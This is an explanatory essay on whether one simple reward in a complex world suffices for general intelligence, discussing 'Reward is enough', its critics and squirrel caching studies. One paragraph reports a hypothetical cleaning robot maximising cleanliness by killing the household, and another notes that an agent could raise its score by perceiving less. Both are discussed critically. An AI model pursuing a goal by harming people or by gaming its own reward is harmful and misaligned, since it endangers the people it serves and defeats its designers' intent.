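# Can a single narrow goal require general intelligence? What squirrels, pebble collectors and other simple-goal examples show

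## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Researchers who study artificial intelligence and those who study animal minds both ask whether an agent with one simple goal, such as gathering food, would have to become broadly intelligent to pursue it well. Some think it would. They argue that the agent would develop perception, memory, planning and social skill because each brings in more food, so one goal in a rich enough world could be enough to produce general intelligence. Sceptics reply that animals and machines reach simple goals all the time with narrow tricks.

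Suppose an agent's only goal is to get berries. In an empty corridor with one berry at the far end, it can get every berry by following the rule "walk forward and eat whatever you touch." Now suppose the agent has the same goal but spends a year in a forest, where the bushes ripen in different months, nothing grows in winter, and other animals steal whatever it sets aside. There, it helps to remember when each bush ripens, store berries in autumn, and guard the store.

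How simple a goal is to state is therefore separate from how simple the world is to act in. Calling a goal narrow means only that a person can state it simply. A complicated world doesn't guarantee a hard problem either. In *Universal Intelligence*, an attempt to define intelligence for any machine, Legg and Hutter (2007) describe an environment full of intricate structure in which the reward is always at its maximum, no matter what the agent does. A forest where ripe berries lay ankle-deep all year would come close, because an agent with no memory would eat as well as a clever one, even with the weather and the thieves as complicated as ever. Legg and Hutter count a problem as difficult when its simplest good solution is complex. By that standard, the corridor and the ankle-deep forest are both easy, and the forest with winters and thieves is hard only if no short rule does well there.

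### Agent, environment and reward

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring more reward. An agent is whatever chooses the actions. Formally, Legg and Hutter treat it as a function that takes in the whole history so far and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The environment is everything outside the agent's decision-making that the agent senses and acts on. For the berry agent, it includes the bushes, the thieves, and the agent's own legs and stomach. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward from the environment. The reward is a single number for how good the situation is, such as 1 for each berry eaten and 0 otherwise. The agent's goal is to maximize cumulative reward, the total of these numbers over time.

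The length of time over which reward is totalled can change which agent does better. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps it trails by about 900 to 936. A common method called discounting builds a time preference into the total by multiplying each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. If the factor is 0.95 per day, a berry a hundred days away counts for about 0.6 per cent of a berry today, so storing food for winter is hardly worthwhile. Planning can therefore be worth a great deal to one agent and almost nothing to another, even if both want berries and live in the same forest.

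The phrase "one goal" is also ambiguous. Legg and Hutter give the example of an animal in training, which in a narrow sense only ever wants treats, but in a broader sense has the goal of doing whatever trick or puzzle the trainer has chosen to reward. If "maximise reward" counts as one goal and anything at all can be rewarded, it is almost trivially true that one goal can require general intelligence. The claim is substantive when the reward is for one fixed thing, such as eating a berry.

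Two hypotheses about reward have confusingly similar names. The older one, the reward hypothesis, comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton and is about what goals are. It holds that maximising the expected total of a single number can express everything we mean by goals and purposes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories. They then prove that a reward which depends only on the agent's latest experience can express those preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

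- Completeness: the preferences rank any two options, or declare a tie.
- Transitivity: they do not run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing the same further possibility, at the same odds, into two options does not reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience in front of two futures may weaken the preference between them, but only by a fixed factor that belongs to that experience. This factor is the discount.

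Some ordinary goals violate the axioms. "As many berries as possible, provided that the risk of meeting a bear stays under one per cent" maximises one quantity while limiting another, and Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this form can break both independence and continuity. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point to values such as happiness and justice, which may not be comparable and would then violate completeness. The goal of simply maximising the number of berries satisfies the axioms.

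The reward-is-enough hypothesis, which David Silver and colleagues proposed in 2021, is that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent in its environment. Bowling and colleagues distinguish this from the reward hypothesis. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and rewards can express all goals, then a system that could learn to maximise whatever reward it was given would be intelligent. But learning to maximise one reward, such as a reward for berries, would not necessarily give a system the ability to maximise the others.

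*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) also objects to the reliance on a single number in *Reward is enough*. It argues that weighing several conflicting objectives is a critical part of intelligence, and that maximising one number will not necessarily bring it about. The objection is weaker where the goal really is one quantity, but even then the berry agent must trade food against safety, because it has to stay alive to keep eating berries.

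### What would count as general intelligence

There is no agreed definition of intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, examines six candidates, including reward optimisation, adaptation to an environment and efficiency in learning, finds all of them inadequate and proposes another. For the berry question, it is mostly enough to define general intelligence in everyday terms, as the ability to achieve many different goals in many different circumstances, including unfamiliar ones. Wang and Goertzel, in their introduction to a volume on artificial general intelligence, likewise require a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas.

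Legg and Hutter turned the idea into mathematics. Their informal definition is that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and their formula for it is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and Υ(π), a capital upsilon, is its score. μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each environment has a weight of 2 to the power −K(μ), so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million. The score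 is found by multiplying each environment's V by its weight and adding up the results over the whole infinite set. Nobody can compute K exactly, so anyone who uses the measure has to approximate it.

Excelling in one complex environment adds little to an agent's total score. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which collects nearly all the reward in chess and little anywhere else. It scores below a simple learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. A berry specialist would score low for the same reason, however many berries it gathered.

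The weights are the weak part of the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, as a reason for weighting them. Another problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that with an unfortunate choice of computer, AIXI, the theoretical agent meant to score highest, scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. Neither objection applies to the idea of scoring an agent over many environments.

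*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) gives a short proof of why testing agents in one environment is not enough. Suppose the best forager spends a year in a forest where nothing happens by chance, and we record its moves. A second agent then makes the same moves in order, ignoring everything it sees. If it starts from the same point in the same forest, it eats exactly as many berries. So in any single environment without chance, an agent that ignores its surroundings can match any other agent's reward, and we cannot tell the two apart by reward alone.

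The proof doesn't apply once chance is involved. If the thief may arrive on Monday or on Thursday, a fixed list of moves will often fail, and looking around becomes useful. Variety within one world can also stand in for a variety of worlds. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) expresses the Legg-Hutter score as the agent's value in a single weighted mixture of environments, where the agent has to cope without knowing which environment it is in. Defenders of narrow goals can therefore reply that one environment may be enough to require general intelligence if it is varied enough. But a berry forest is far less varied than a mixture of everything computable. The mixture also rewards different things in different worlds, while the forest rewards only berries.

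In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and thinks that skill itself is the wrong thing to measure. Designers can give a system any level of skill at a known task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. Chollet gives the example of a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one on record. With enough recordings it could master any video game, but it would be almost no better prepared for anything else. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game using a general ability to learn, so their skill is fair evidence of that ability, whereas a machine's skill may only be evidence of its data. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks.

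Chollet argues against inferring intelligence from a skill, which leaves open whether the long pursuit of a narrow goal, such as getting berries, could build intelligence along the way. He also holds that human cognition arose as a solution to specific problems in specific environments, and that it turned out to be useful for playing the piano and solving problems in linear algebra.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a definition based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while one based on skill acquisition may be so tight that it measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. A case that counts as general intelligence under both definitions therefore supports the claim more strongly than a case that counts under only one.

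### The argument, step by step

With these terms the claim becomes an argument that one can check line by line:

1. The goal is simple.
2. The world in which the agent pursues it is complex.
3. High success in that world needs many abilities, such as perception, memory, planning and the handling of rivals.
4. An optimiser that reaches high success will therefore have those abilities.
5. Together, those abilities amount to general intelligence.

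Here, an optimiser is any agent that learning or selection has shaped towards getting more reward. Hardly anyone would dispute lines 1 and 2 for the forest. Line 4 follows from line 3, but it covers only optimisers that reach the maximum reward, and many will not. A learner may settle into eating summer berries and starve in January. An agent that tries to maximise a quantity may never reach the maximum, as Abel and colleagues note by quoting Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Line 5 is doubtful for another reason. The agent's memory might work only for bushes, and its winter planning might be a fixed urge to hoard when the days grow short. Such specialised abilities could let the agent store enough food for winter but leave it helpless with any other goal.

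The argument depends mostly on the word "needs" in line 3. A goal requires an ability if no agent without that ability could reach the stated level of success. Often the ability only helps, so agents with it do better but agents without it still succeed. A goal produces an ability if learning or selection for that goal creates the ability. It elicits an ability if it makes the agent use one it already had from elsewhere, as when a botanist lost in the forest finds berries using what she learned at university. Selection for finding berries may produce a good memory because memory helps, even though the goal never required it. A goal may also require an ability that a particular learner never manages to develop.

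Whether an ability is required or merely helpful depends on the level of success demanded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best possible forager without memory gathers 3,000 berries a year and the best with memory gathers 3,400. If the agent needs 2,500 berries to stay alive, survival does not require memory, but gathering 3,200 does. If the standard is the most that any agent could gather, every ability that raises that maximum by even one berry is required. Claims about the best possible agent are therefore much stronger than claims about an agent that does well enough, and evidence for the weaker claims does not establish the stronger ones.

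So for any squirrel, robot or game-playing program offered as an example, one has to ask what level of success is meant, where the ability came from, and whether it transfers. Evolution, a designer or a mass of training data may have supplied the ability before the agent took up the goal. The ability transfers if the agent can use what it gained in one task to succeed in a different one. To test this in the berry agent, one can stop rewarding berries, start rewarding something else, such as finding water or opening a latch, and see whether the agent learns the new task any faster than one that has never foraged.

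## The squirrel, the kitchen robot and the pebble collector

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis in *Reward is enough* (2021). Intelligence includes many abilities, and researchers have usually given each its own objective, such as recognising objects in images for perception, parsing sentences for language, or finding the equilibrium of a game for social intelligence. *Reward is enough* proposes that one objective, getting more reward, is enough to drive behaviour that shows most or all of these abilities, provided that the world is complex.

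The paper argues that a single goal also explains why an ability exists. An animal has to tell crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten, while a program can learn to sort pictures of the two without any such reason. The goal also determines how abilities fit together, because each is valuable only for what it adds to the total reward. The paper makes this case mainly through examples.

### The squirrel

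Silver and colleagues treat the squirrel's brain as the agent, and its body, the nuts and the other squirrels as part of the environment. The reward is satiation, or negative hunger. They write that the brain "must presumably" have six abilities to minimise hunger.

Perception lets the squirrel identify good nuts, and a squirrel that cannot tell a nut from a stone will starve. Knowledge lets it understand nuts. The paper defines knowledge as any information inside the agent, inborn or learned, so every squirrel that feeds itself has some. Motor control lets it collect nuts. According to the paper, this is hard because the right movement depends on the squirrel's muscles and skeleton, on the leaves, branches or soil under the nut, on the nut's size and shape, on wind, rain and snow, and on the squirrel's age and injuries. A short list of fixed movements would fail in many combinations of these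 conditions.

The squirrel uses the other three abilities to manage its caches, the hidden stores it lives on later. Planning helps it choose where to put them, memory helps it find them again, and social intelligence helps it bluff about where they are so that nobody steals them. But a squirrel could get by with simpler substitutes. It might bury every nut at the foot of the nearest tree and dig at the feet of trees all winter, without remembering any cache. It might also bury twice as many nuts as it needs and let thieves take half. Whether these tricks work as well as planning, memory and bluffing depends on the wood and the thieves. The paper has no data on this, though biologists have studied it in food-storing animals.

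The exact wording of the squirrel's goal also affects how much ability it can reward. In the paper's text, the squirrel minimises hunger, while in the caption to the illustration it maximises food consumption. Hunger can fall to zero, and once a squirrel can keep it there all year, a better memory adds nothing to its reward. Food consumption is limited only by the size of the stomach, so the goal of maximising it can reward more ability.

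### The kitchen robot

The kitchen robot is rewarded for cleanliness, which a person might judge by occasional inspection. It needs perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, knowledge of what the utensils are, motor control to handle them, and memory of where they are. Silver and colleagues add language, to predict future mess from what people say, and social intelligence, to encourage young children to make less mess. Perception alone is hard, because the robot will encounter utensils that are in clutter, behind other objects, under glare, encrusted with food or damaged.

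How useful language and social skill are to the robot depends on how the person inspects the kitchen. If the person always inspects at nine in the evening and the robot can clean up any mess within an hour, a robot that understands no speech can wait until eight, clean everything and collect the full reward. If the person comes at unpredictable times, the robot benefits from overhearing that the children are about to bake a cake.

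Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects the example. Silver and colleagues write that behaviour that maximises cleanliness must yield all of these abilities. Glukhov replies that the robot could also make the kitchen perfectly clean by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, a designer has to tell the robot beforehand what it must not do, since nobody can let a robot learn by trial and error that it should not kill. People also have to show it what counts as clean, from spotless glasses to the absence of smells.

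There are two good replies. If the reward comes from human inspection, a robot that kills the inspectors cuts off its own reward. And a robot that destroyed a household would still need perception, motor control and probably planning, so it would be dangerous but not stupid. But Glukhov's example shows that a goal can have a solution that bypasses some of the listed abilities, since a robot that removes the children doesn't need to coax them. And where people supply the prohibitions and the examples of cleanliness, that part of the robot's competence comes from those people, not from pursuing the goal.

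### The pebble collector

The pebble collector has a deliberately trivial goal. It receives a reward of +1 each time it collects a round pebble. Silver and colleagues write that to do this well, it may need to classify pebbles, handle them, store them and find its way to pebble beaches. It may also need to understand how waves and tides distribute pebbles, persuade people to help, and use tools and vehicles. Eventually, it may quarry and shape new pebbles, invent technologies for collecting them, or build a corporation that does so.

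"Reward Is Enough" uses the pebble collector to answer the suspicion that only a carefully designed reward could lead to general intelligence. It argues that the choice of reward matters little because the difficulty lies in the environment, and agents with very different goals face the same difficulties. A squirrel rewarded for long life, freedom from pain or number of offspring would still have to perceive, move about and handle things. So would a kitchen robot rewarded for the healthiness of the family's meals or the user's praise. Collecting pebbles, gathering nuts and cleaning plates all require an agent to get to places and manipulate objects, and people can help or hinder it with any of them.

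This holds only for some rewards. An agent that receives +1 for every minute it lies still under a rock needs almost no abilities, no matter how complex the beach around it is. "Reward is enough" says the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward, which allows for such exceptions. The reward has to be for something the agent can keep getting more of, and that becomes harder to get as the easy supply runs out.

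These examples also differ from the trivial version of the claim, in which a trainer directly rewards the behaviour they want. The pebble collector gets no reward for talking, so if it learns to persuade people, it does so only because persuasion brings in pebbles.

### An interpretation, a necessity and a conjecture

*Reward is enough* makes three claims of different strength. The first is an interpretation, that we can understand intelligence and its abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. The second is a claim of necessity, that in sufficiently complex environments "any behaviour that maximises reward must necessarily exhibit those abilities". The third is a conjecture, that powerful agents which learn by trial and error will in practice develop these abilities in complex environments. Someone could accept either of the first two claims without the third. For example, they could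 believe that a perfect pebble collector would need to build tools but doubt that any learner would discover how.

This interpretation is the easiest to accept but the hardest to test. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, Roitblat calls the reasoning circular because Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by reward maximisation. He compares this to the explanation given by Molière's doctor that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power.

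The best reply is to name a particular goal and a particular ability. The claim that collecting the most pebbles in a month requires building a cart is not circular, because it could be false. The paper also defines general intelligence separately from reward, by the variety of goals an agent can achieve, so the definitions alone don't settle whether pursuing one reward leads to general intelligence.

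The argument risks being circular when it starts from an ability that an animal already has and infers a reward that must have required it. Roitblat cites a warning by the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on arches, and artists have decorated the roughly triangular spaces between them, called spandrels. The spaces are there because of the arches, not because the architect wanted somewhere to put pictures. An animal's ability could likewise be a by-product of something else, so showing that it helps the animal to eat does not establish that the need to eat produced it.

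The claim of necessity also looks weaker on a close reading. Silver and colleagues first say that success in the natural world demands a variety of abilities, and then conclude that any behaviour that maximises reward in such environments must show them. As in the argument about the berry agent, the conclusion follows almost by definition, so the argument depends on the premise that success demands those abilities. They support this premise with examples, but their wording there is more cautious. They write "must presumably" for the squirrel and "may need" for the pebble collector.

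### When a cart is worth building

We can test the premise on a single ability, toolmaking, with made-up numbers. Suppose the agent collects 100 pebbles a day by hand. It could instead spend 10 days building a cart, collecting nothing, and then collect 300 a day. If T days remain, working by hand yields 100 × T pebbles and building the cart yields 300 × (T − 10). The two totals are equal when T is 15.

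| Days remaining | Total by hand | Total with the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 15 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 365 | 36,500 | 106,500 |

With 30 days left, an agent that cannot make tools can collect at most 3,000 pebbles, so toolmaking is necessary to reach the maximum or any target above 3,000. With 12 days left, an agent with the same goal, beach and materials must not build the cart if it is to maximise reward.

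The same calculation applies to other investments. If a project takes b days and multiplies the daily yield by k, it beats working by hand when T is greater than b × k / (k − 1). For the cart, that is 10 × 3 / 2, or 15 days. A corporation that takes 1,000 days to set up and then collects 100 times as much as working by hand breaks even after about 1,010 days. So the more ambitious items on the paper's list are worthwhile only when the agent has years to work with. If the agent must first work out how to build a cart, each day of experimenting raises the cart's break-even point by a day and a half. An agent that spends 20 days on failed designs before it starts building must have more than 45 days at the outset for the cart to be worthwhile.

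Silver and colleagues allow the total reward to be a sum over a fixed number of steps, a discounted sum, or an average per step, but do not say which one their examples use. This choice can determine whether the agent should build the cart. An agent that maximises its average over an unlimited future should always build it, because the ten lost days do not affect that average. An agent that discounts future pebbles should build it only when the daily discount factor is above about 0.896, the number whose tenth power is one third. At a factor of 0.95, building the cart gives about 1.8 times the discounted total of working by hand, and at 0.85 only about 0.6 times.

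The supply of pebbles also matters. If the beach holds only 1,500 pebbles and there is no other beach, the agent can clear it by hand in 15 days. Using the cart would also take 15 days, ten to build it and five to collect the pebbles, so the cart never increases the total, however long the agent lives. The authors could fairly reply that their agent would go on to quarry and shape new pebbles, but that reply shows that the need for tools depends on the rock, the beach and the time available at least as much as on the goal.

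Defenders of the hypothesis can also say that they always had long-lived agents and the natural world in mind. The paper does describe long streams of experience and environments as rich as those of animals and people. With that restriction, it is plausible that many abilities are necessary. But they are then necessary only for the best possible behaviour over a long life, and an agent that merely does well may manage without the cart.

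### From many skills to general intelligence

Even an agent with every skill on the pebble list might have only a collection of specialised abilities. Silver and colleagues answer this objection by treating generalisation as happening within one life in one world. A fruit-eating animal may come across a new tree every day, and it may be injured, live through a drought or face an invading species. It never meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to apply what it has learned to new ones. It also has to pursue many subgoals to earn its single reward, such as foraging, fighting and fleeing. They conclude that one reward in a sufficiently rich world should be enough for general intelligence.

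Vamplew and colleagues, in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agree that an agent with a single reward may learn to cope with new situations. But they doubt that it will cope with a new task, because an agent that has only ever observed one reward signal has no basis for adapting when the signal changes. They prefer an agent that receives several separate rewards and learns about all of them, including those it does not currently pursue. If its priorities change, it can switch almost at once to behaviour it has already learned.

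The pebble collector shows how far this objection applies. If someone starts rewarding it for driftwood instead, its count of past pebbles won't help. But if it has learned how tides move objects along the coast, it already knows where to look for wood, and the cart can carry wood as well as stones. Knowledge of how the world works carries over to the new task. An agent that has learned only which movements bring pebbles, and not why, would have to start again. The single reward does not determine which kind of agent will result. The paper makes no promise on this point, since its main hypothesis is neutral about how the agent works inside.

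### What a learner needs besides reward

Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from little experience. They write that how quickly and how far abilities emerge will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and its built-in biases, and that one can construct artificial environments in which learning fails. As practical evidence, they cite programs that learned games and robotic grasping from reward, including DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero, but they acknowledge that these tasks are far narrower than an animal's life.

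The cart shows why the missing guarantee matters. Suppose the agent can do five things each day, building a cart takes the right choice ten days in a row, and any wrong choice ruins the work. An agent that acts at random will succeed about once in 9.8 million attempts, or roughly once every 270,000 years at ten days per attempt. Until its first success, the agent receives no sign that carts are useful, while picking up pebbles adds to its collection every day. An agent that only makes small improvements to what already works would become excellent at picking up pebbles and never build a cart, even if it had a lifetime in which to use one.

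"Reward is Enough" responds that a good learner uses more than the reward itself. It can learn to predict future reward from what it sees now, which gives it earlier signs that it is making progress. It can also predict the results of its actions and use those predictions to plan. And it can watch others. A pebble collector that sees a farmer pushing a cart can get the idea of using one much sooner. But some of its ability then comes from the farmer, and the richness of the environment includes other agents' intelligence.

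Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among actions that are already available. A mouse in a dark cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar as a bat does, however useful that would be. In AI, the designers supply the possible actions. AlphaZero, for example, started with the rules of the game, a way to search through possible moves, and a form of input and output suited to board games. Roitblat concludes that such systems owe much of their success to the people who reduced the problem to a form a machine could solve.

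Part of this criticism is mistaken. Roitblat attributes to *Reward is enough* the view that learning starts from a blank slate, but his evidence is a quotation from an earlier paper on AlphaZero. *Reward is enough* explicitly allows for innate knowledge, with evolution or a designer providing whatever the agent needs from the start. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. An agent can also combine simple actions into new ones, so it doesn't need a built-in "build a cart" action if it can grasp, lift and join pieces of wood.

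The reply leaves the rest of the criticism unanswered. If evolution or a designer provides an ability in advance, the agent did not acquire it by pursuing its own reward. Animals' inborn abilities can be traced to a single goal if evolution is treated as a search for reproductive success, but that goal is reproduction, not the animal's own reward, and the search took countless generations. For machines, the same argument traces built-in abilities to designers, who had many purposes.

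### One reward signal or several

The examples also assume that a single number can serve as the reward, and Silver and colleagues write that it can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues object that fixed weights rule out some sensible compromises. For example, suppose a squirrel must settle in one place for the winter. The open field scores 10 for food and 0 for safety, the burrow scores 0 for food and 10 for safety, and the hedge scores 4 for each. If food has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the field is worth 10w, the burrow 10(1 − w) and the hedge always 4. Since either w or 1 − w is at least one half, the field or the burrow is always worth at least 5. No choice of weights makes the hedge the best option, although it is the only place where the squirrel would neither starve nor get eaten.

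A single reward number can still lead the squirrel to the hedge if it is not a weighted sum. If the reward for the winter is the smaller of the squirrel's food and its safety, the hedge scores 4 and the other places score 0. Vamplew and colleagues also point to preferences that no single number can represent, such as putting any gain in safety above any amount of food. This problem does not arise when the goal is a plain count of pebbles.

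Vamplew and colleagues also argue that the squirrel example misdescribes animals. Hunger, thirst, pain and the need for company are separate drives that work on different timescales. An animal has to respond to pain immediately, but it can go hours or days without eating. The body uses several signals to regulate salt alone. One region at the front of the human brain may put different rewards on a common scale, but the value it gives to food rises when a person is hungry, and the value it gives to drink rises when they are thirsty. Vamplew and colleagues count these changes as evidence against a single objective, though the separate drives are better evidence. The changes are weak evidence on their own, because a squirrel that minimised only hunger would also value a nut more when it was hungry.

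The strongest reply to Vamplew and colleagues is one they discuss themselves: an agent with one overall goal could develop several internal rewards that serve it. Evolution similarly selected for reproduction and produced animals that enjoy the taste of nutrients long before those nutrients affect how many offspring they have. Vamplew and colleagues object that a machine would have to modify its own internal structure to do this, and that designers would do better to build in several rewards from the start. That is sound engineering advice, but in giving it they concede that a single goal could produce an agent with many goals. They also concede that a single reward is enough for knowledge, learning, imitation and the beginnings of language, though not for the full complexity of human conversation, where a speaker may want to persuade a listener without losing their trust.

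Byrnes (2021), in *Reward Is Not Enough*, describes a case in which a single reward signal fails inside one brain. Suppose a designer wants a bird to learn to sing. While it practises, the reward should be higher the better the song sounds, so that the bird learns which throat movements to make. But the bird also has to divide its time between practising and looking for food, and the worse it sings, the more practice it needs. For that decision, practice should be more rewarding the worse the song sounds. Rewarding improvement instead of quality does not help, because a bird that sings badly and improves slowly would find practice unrewarding when it should keep going. Byrnes's solution is to send one signal to the part of the brain that controls the song and a different signal to the part that decides how to spend time. He writes that evolution produced the same solution.

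An agent with enough foresight could avoid part of the problem. Like building the cart, practice takes time now and brings reward later, so an agent that maximises its total reward over a long life might practise because it expects to sing well in the spring. Byrnes doubts that a bird can have so complicated a thought, or that genes could identify it and mark it as desirable. The reward for good singing would also tempt a bird that already sings well to keep singing when it should be eating. The example therefore shows that one signal is a poor way to train a small brain, but leaves open whether a much more capable learner could succeed with one.

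In another of Byrnes's examples, a camper named Ned wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. If his brain adjusted every connection to make such a bad experience less likely, he would become less keen on camping, as intended. But he would also become less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, or to recognise a spider when he sees one. If reward trains perception as well as decisions, an agent can improve its score by seeing less. Byrnes points out that brains avoid this by training much of their sensory processing on prediction, with no direct role for the main reward.

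Byrnes expects the authors to answer that a system with several learning signals is still a reinforcement learner, only a more sophisticated one. Their paper supports that answer by saying that agents may learn from signals besides reward, including predictions of what they will observe. A footnote also allows the internal reward to differ from the designer's intended goal.

Byrnes's deeper complaint is that the paper does not separate learning within a lifetime from evolution. If the claim is about evolution, he finds it trivial, since humans are proof that selection for reproduction can lead to intelligence. If it is about a single reward signal that trains a whole brain during one life, he thinks it is mostly false for animals and probably wrong for AI. The evolutionary claim is less trivial than he suggests when the goal is narrow, because selection for collecting pebbles might not produce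 human-level intelligence even though selection for reproduction once did. But Byrnes is right that defenders of the claim have to say which process they mean, because an ability that evolved is not evidence of what a reward can teach.

### The 2025 restatement and Ineffable Intelligence

Silver and Sutton, two of the four authors, returned to the idea four years later in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI systems have relied too heavily on human-produced data, and that future systems should learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. They want rewards to come from measurable consequences, such as a heart rate, an exam result or the strength of a material, instead of from an expert's opinion of whether an action looks good. The world has many such signals, but they write that there is an argument that even one, "optimised with great effectiveness, may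 be sufficient to induce broadly capable intelligence". As before, their reason is that achieving a simple goal in a complex environment may often require many skills.

The 2025 restatement is bolder in one respect and more cautious in others. The 2021 hypothesis was that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A footnote in the 2025 paper says that intelligence "can emerge naturally" from that maximisation, which is a claim about what produces intelligence. But the next paragraph of the main text says that a single reward does not seem to provide what people want from a general-purpose AI, which is a system they can steer towards any goal they choose.

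Silver and Sutton therefore propose a reward that adapts to the user. A neural network would observe the agent's interactions with the user and the world and output a single number as the reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps, and for one who wants to learn Spanish, on exam results. The user's satisfaction would then correct the network over time. One can still describe this as a single overall goal, pleasing the user, as Silver and Sutton do in a footnote. But it is no longer a narrow goal like collecting pebbles, because the user can ask for anything. If such a system became generally intelligent, that would be little evidence about whether a fixed, simple reward would have been enough.

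The paper also contains evidence against the hypothesis as a description of AI so far. Silver and Sutton list many games and control tasks that reinforcement learning had mastered in simulation, but acknowledge that these agents did not progress from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended real-world problems. Systems trained on human text achieved a much wider range of abilities. A defender can answer that a board game is a poor substitute for the natural world, and that nobody has yet given a powerful learner one reward and a rich environment for long enough. That answer defends the hypothesis but adds no evidence for it. Even AlphaProof, a mathematics program that Silver and Sutton present as an early example of the new approach, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians before generating a hundred million more.

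Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, to build on these ideas. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*. The company aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In September it hired six people it calls cofounders, four of whom had worked with Silver at Google DeepMind. Silver's stated aim, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In an interview cited in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves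 to a renewable source.

The company has no known published results that bear on the hypothesis. Folha de Pernambuco describes it as working in secrecy, and Kahn notes that it confirmed the new hires but declined to comment further. Its funding and staff show that investors and experienced researchers take reinforcement learning seriously, but not that one narrow goal can produce general intelligence. A direct test would need a system that learned from a single fixed reward, with little or no human data, and then applied what it had learned to an unrelated task.

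## What squirrels and jays do when they store food

Nobody has run such a test on a machine, but biologists have tested real squirrels for several of the abilities that Silver and colleagues attribute to their imaginary one. Grey squirrels are scatter-hoarders, meaning they bury nuts one at a time all over their home range. They hide thousands in late summer and autumn and dig them up through the winter. Jays and other birds of the crow family also scatter-hoard, and researchers have studied their memory and planning more closely than any squirrel's.

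### Finding buried nuts

In *Grey squirrels remember the locations of buried nuts*, Jacobs and Liman (1991) tested biologists' long-held assumption that grey squirrels forget where they bury nuts and find them again by smell. If that were true, squirrels would not need memory to stay fed through the winter. The experiment used eight hand-raised males in an outdoor enclosure of about 45 square metres. Each squirrel buried about ten hazelnuts, and the experimenters dug them up. After 2, 4 or 12 days, they buried fresh nuts in the squirrel's own sites and in an equal number of sites other squirrels had chosen, then let the squirrel back in. No squirrel had touched the fresh nuts, so a squirrel relying on smell alone should have found the nuts in its own sites and in the other sites equally easily.

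The squirrels favoured their own sites. After two days, they dug up an average of 2.7 of their own nuts for each nut from another squirrel's site, although the areas they searched held only 1.3 of their own for each of the others. After four or twelve days, the ratios were 2.3 and 1.6. The pattern held in 27 of the 30 trials.

Memory gave the squirrels a real but modest advantage over smell alone. In one typical trial, a squirrel called Alvin dug up ten nuts from an area that held nine of his own and six others. Seven of the ten were his own, compared with the six expected if he had used only smell. This comparison may understate his memory, which could also have helped him choose the area to search. But the squirrels always took at least one nut from a site they had not chosen, so they were using smell too.

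In the enclosure, memory helped the squirrels, but they could have found plenty of nuts by smell alone. Jacobs and Liman think memory may matter more in the wild. Snow covers the ground in much of the species' range for much of the winter, and a squirrel's survival may then depend on remembering at least some of its sites. Predators can also make memory more valuable. Fox squirrels, a related species, prefer to bury nuts in open fields, where a thief has to search slowly in full view of predators while the owner can run straight from one remembered site to the next.

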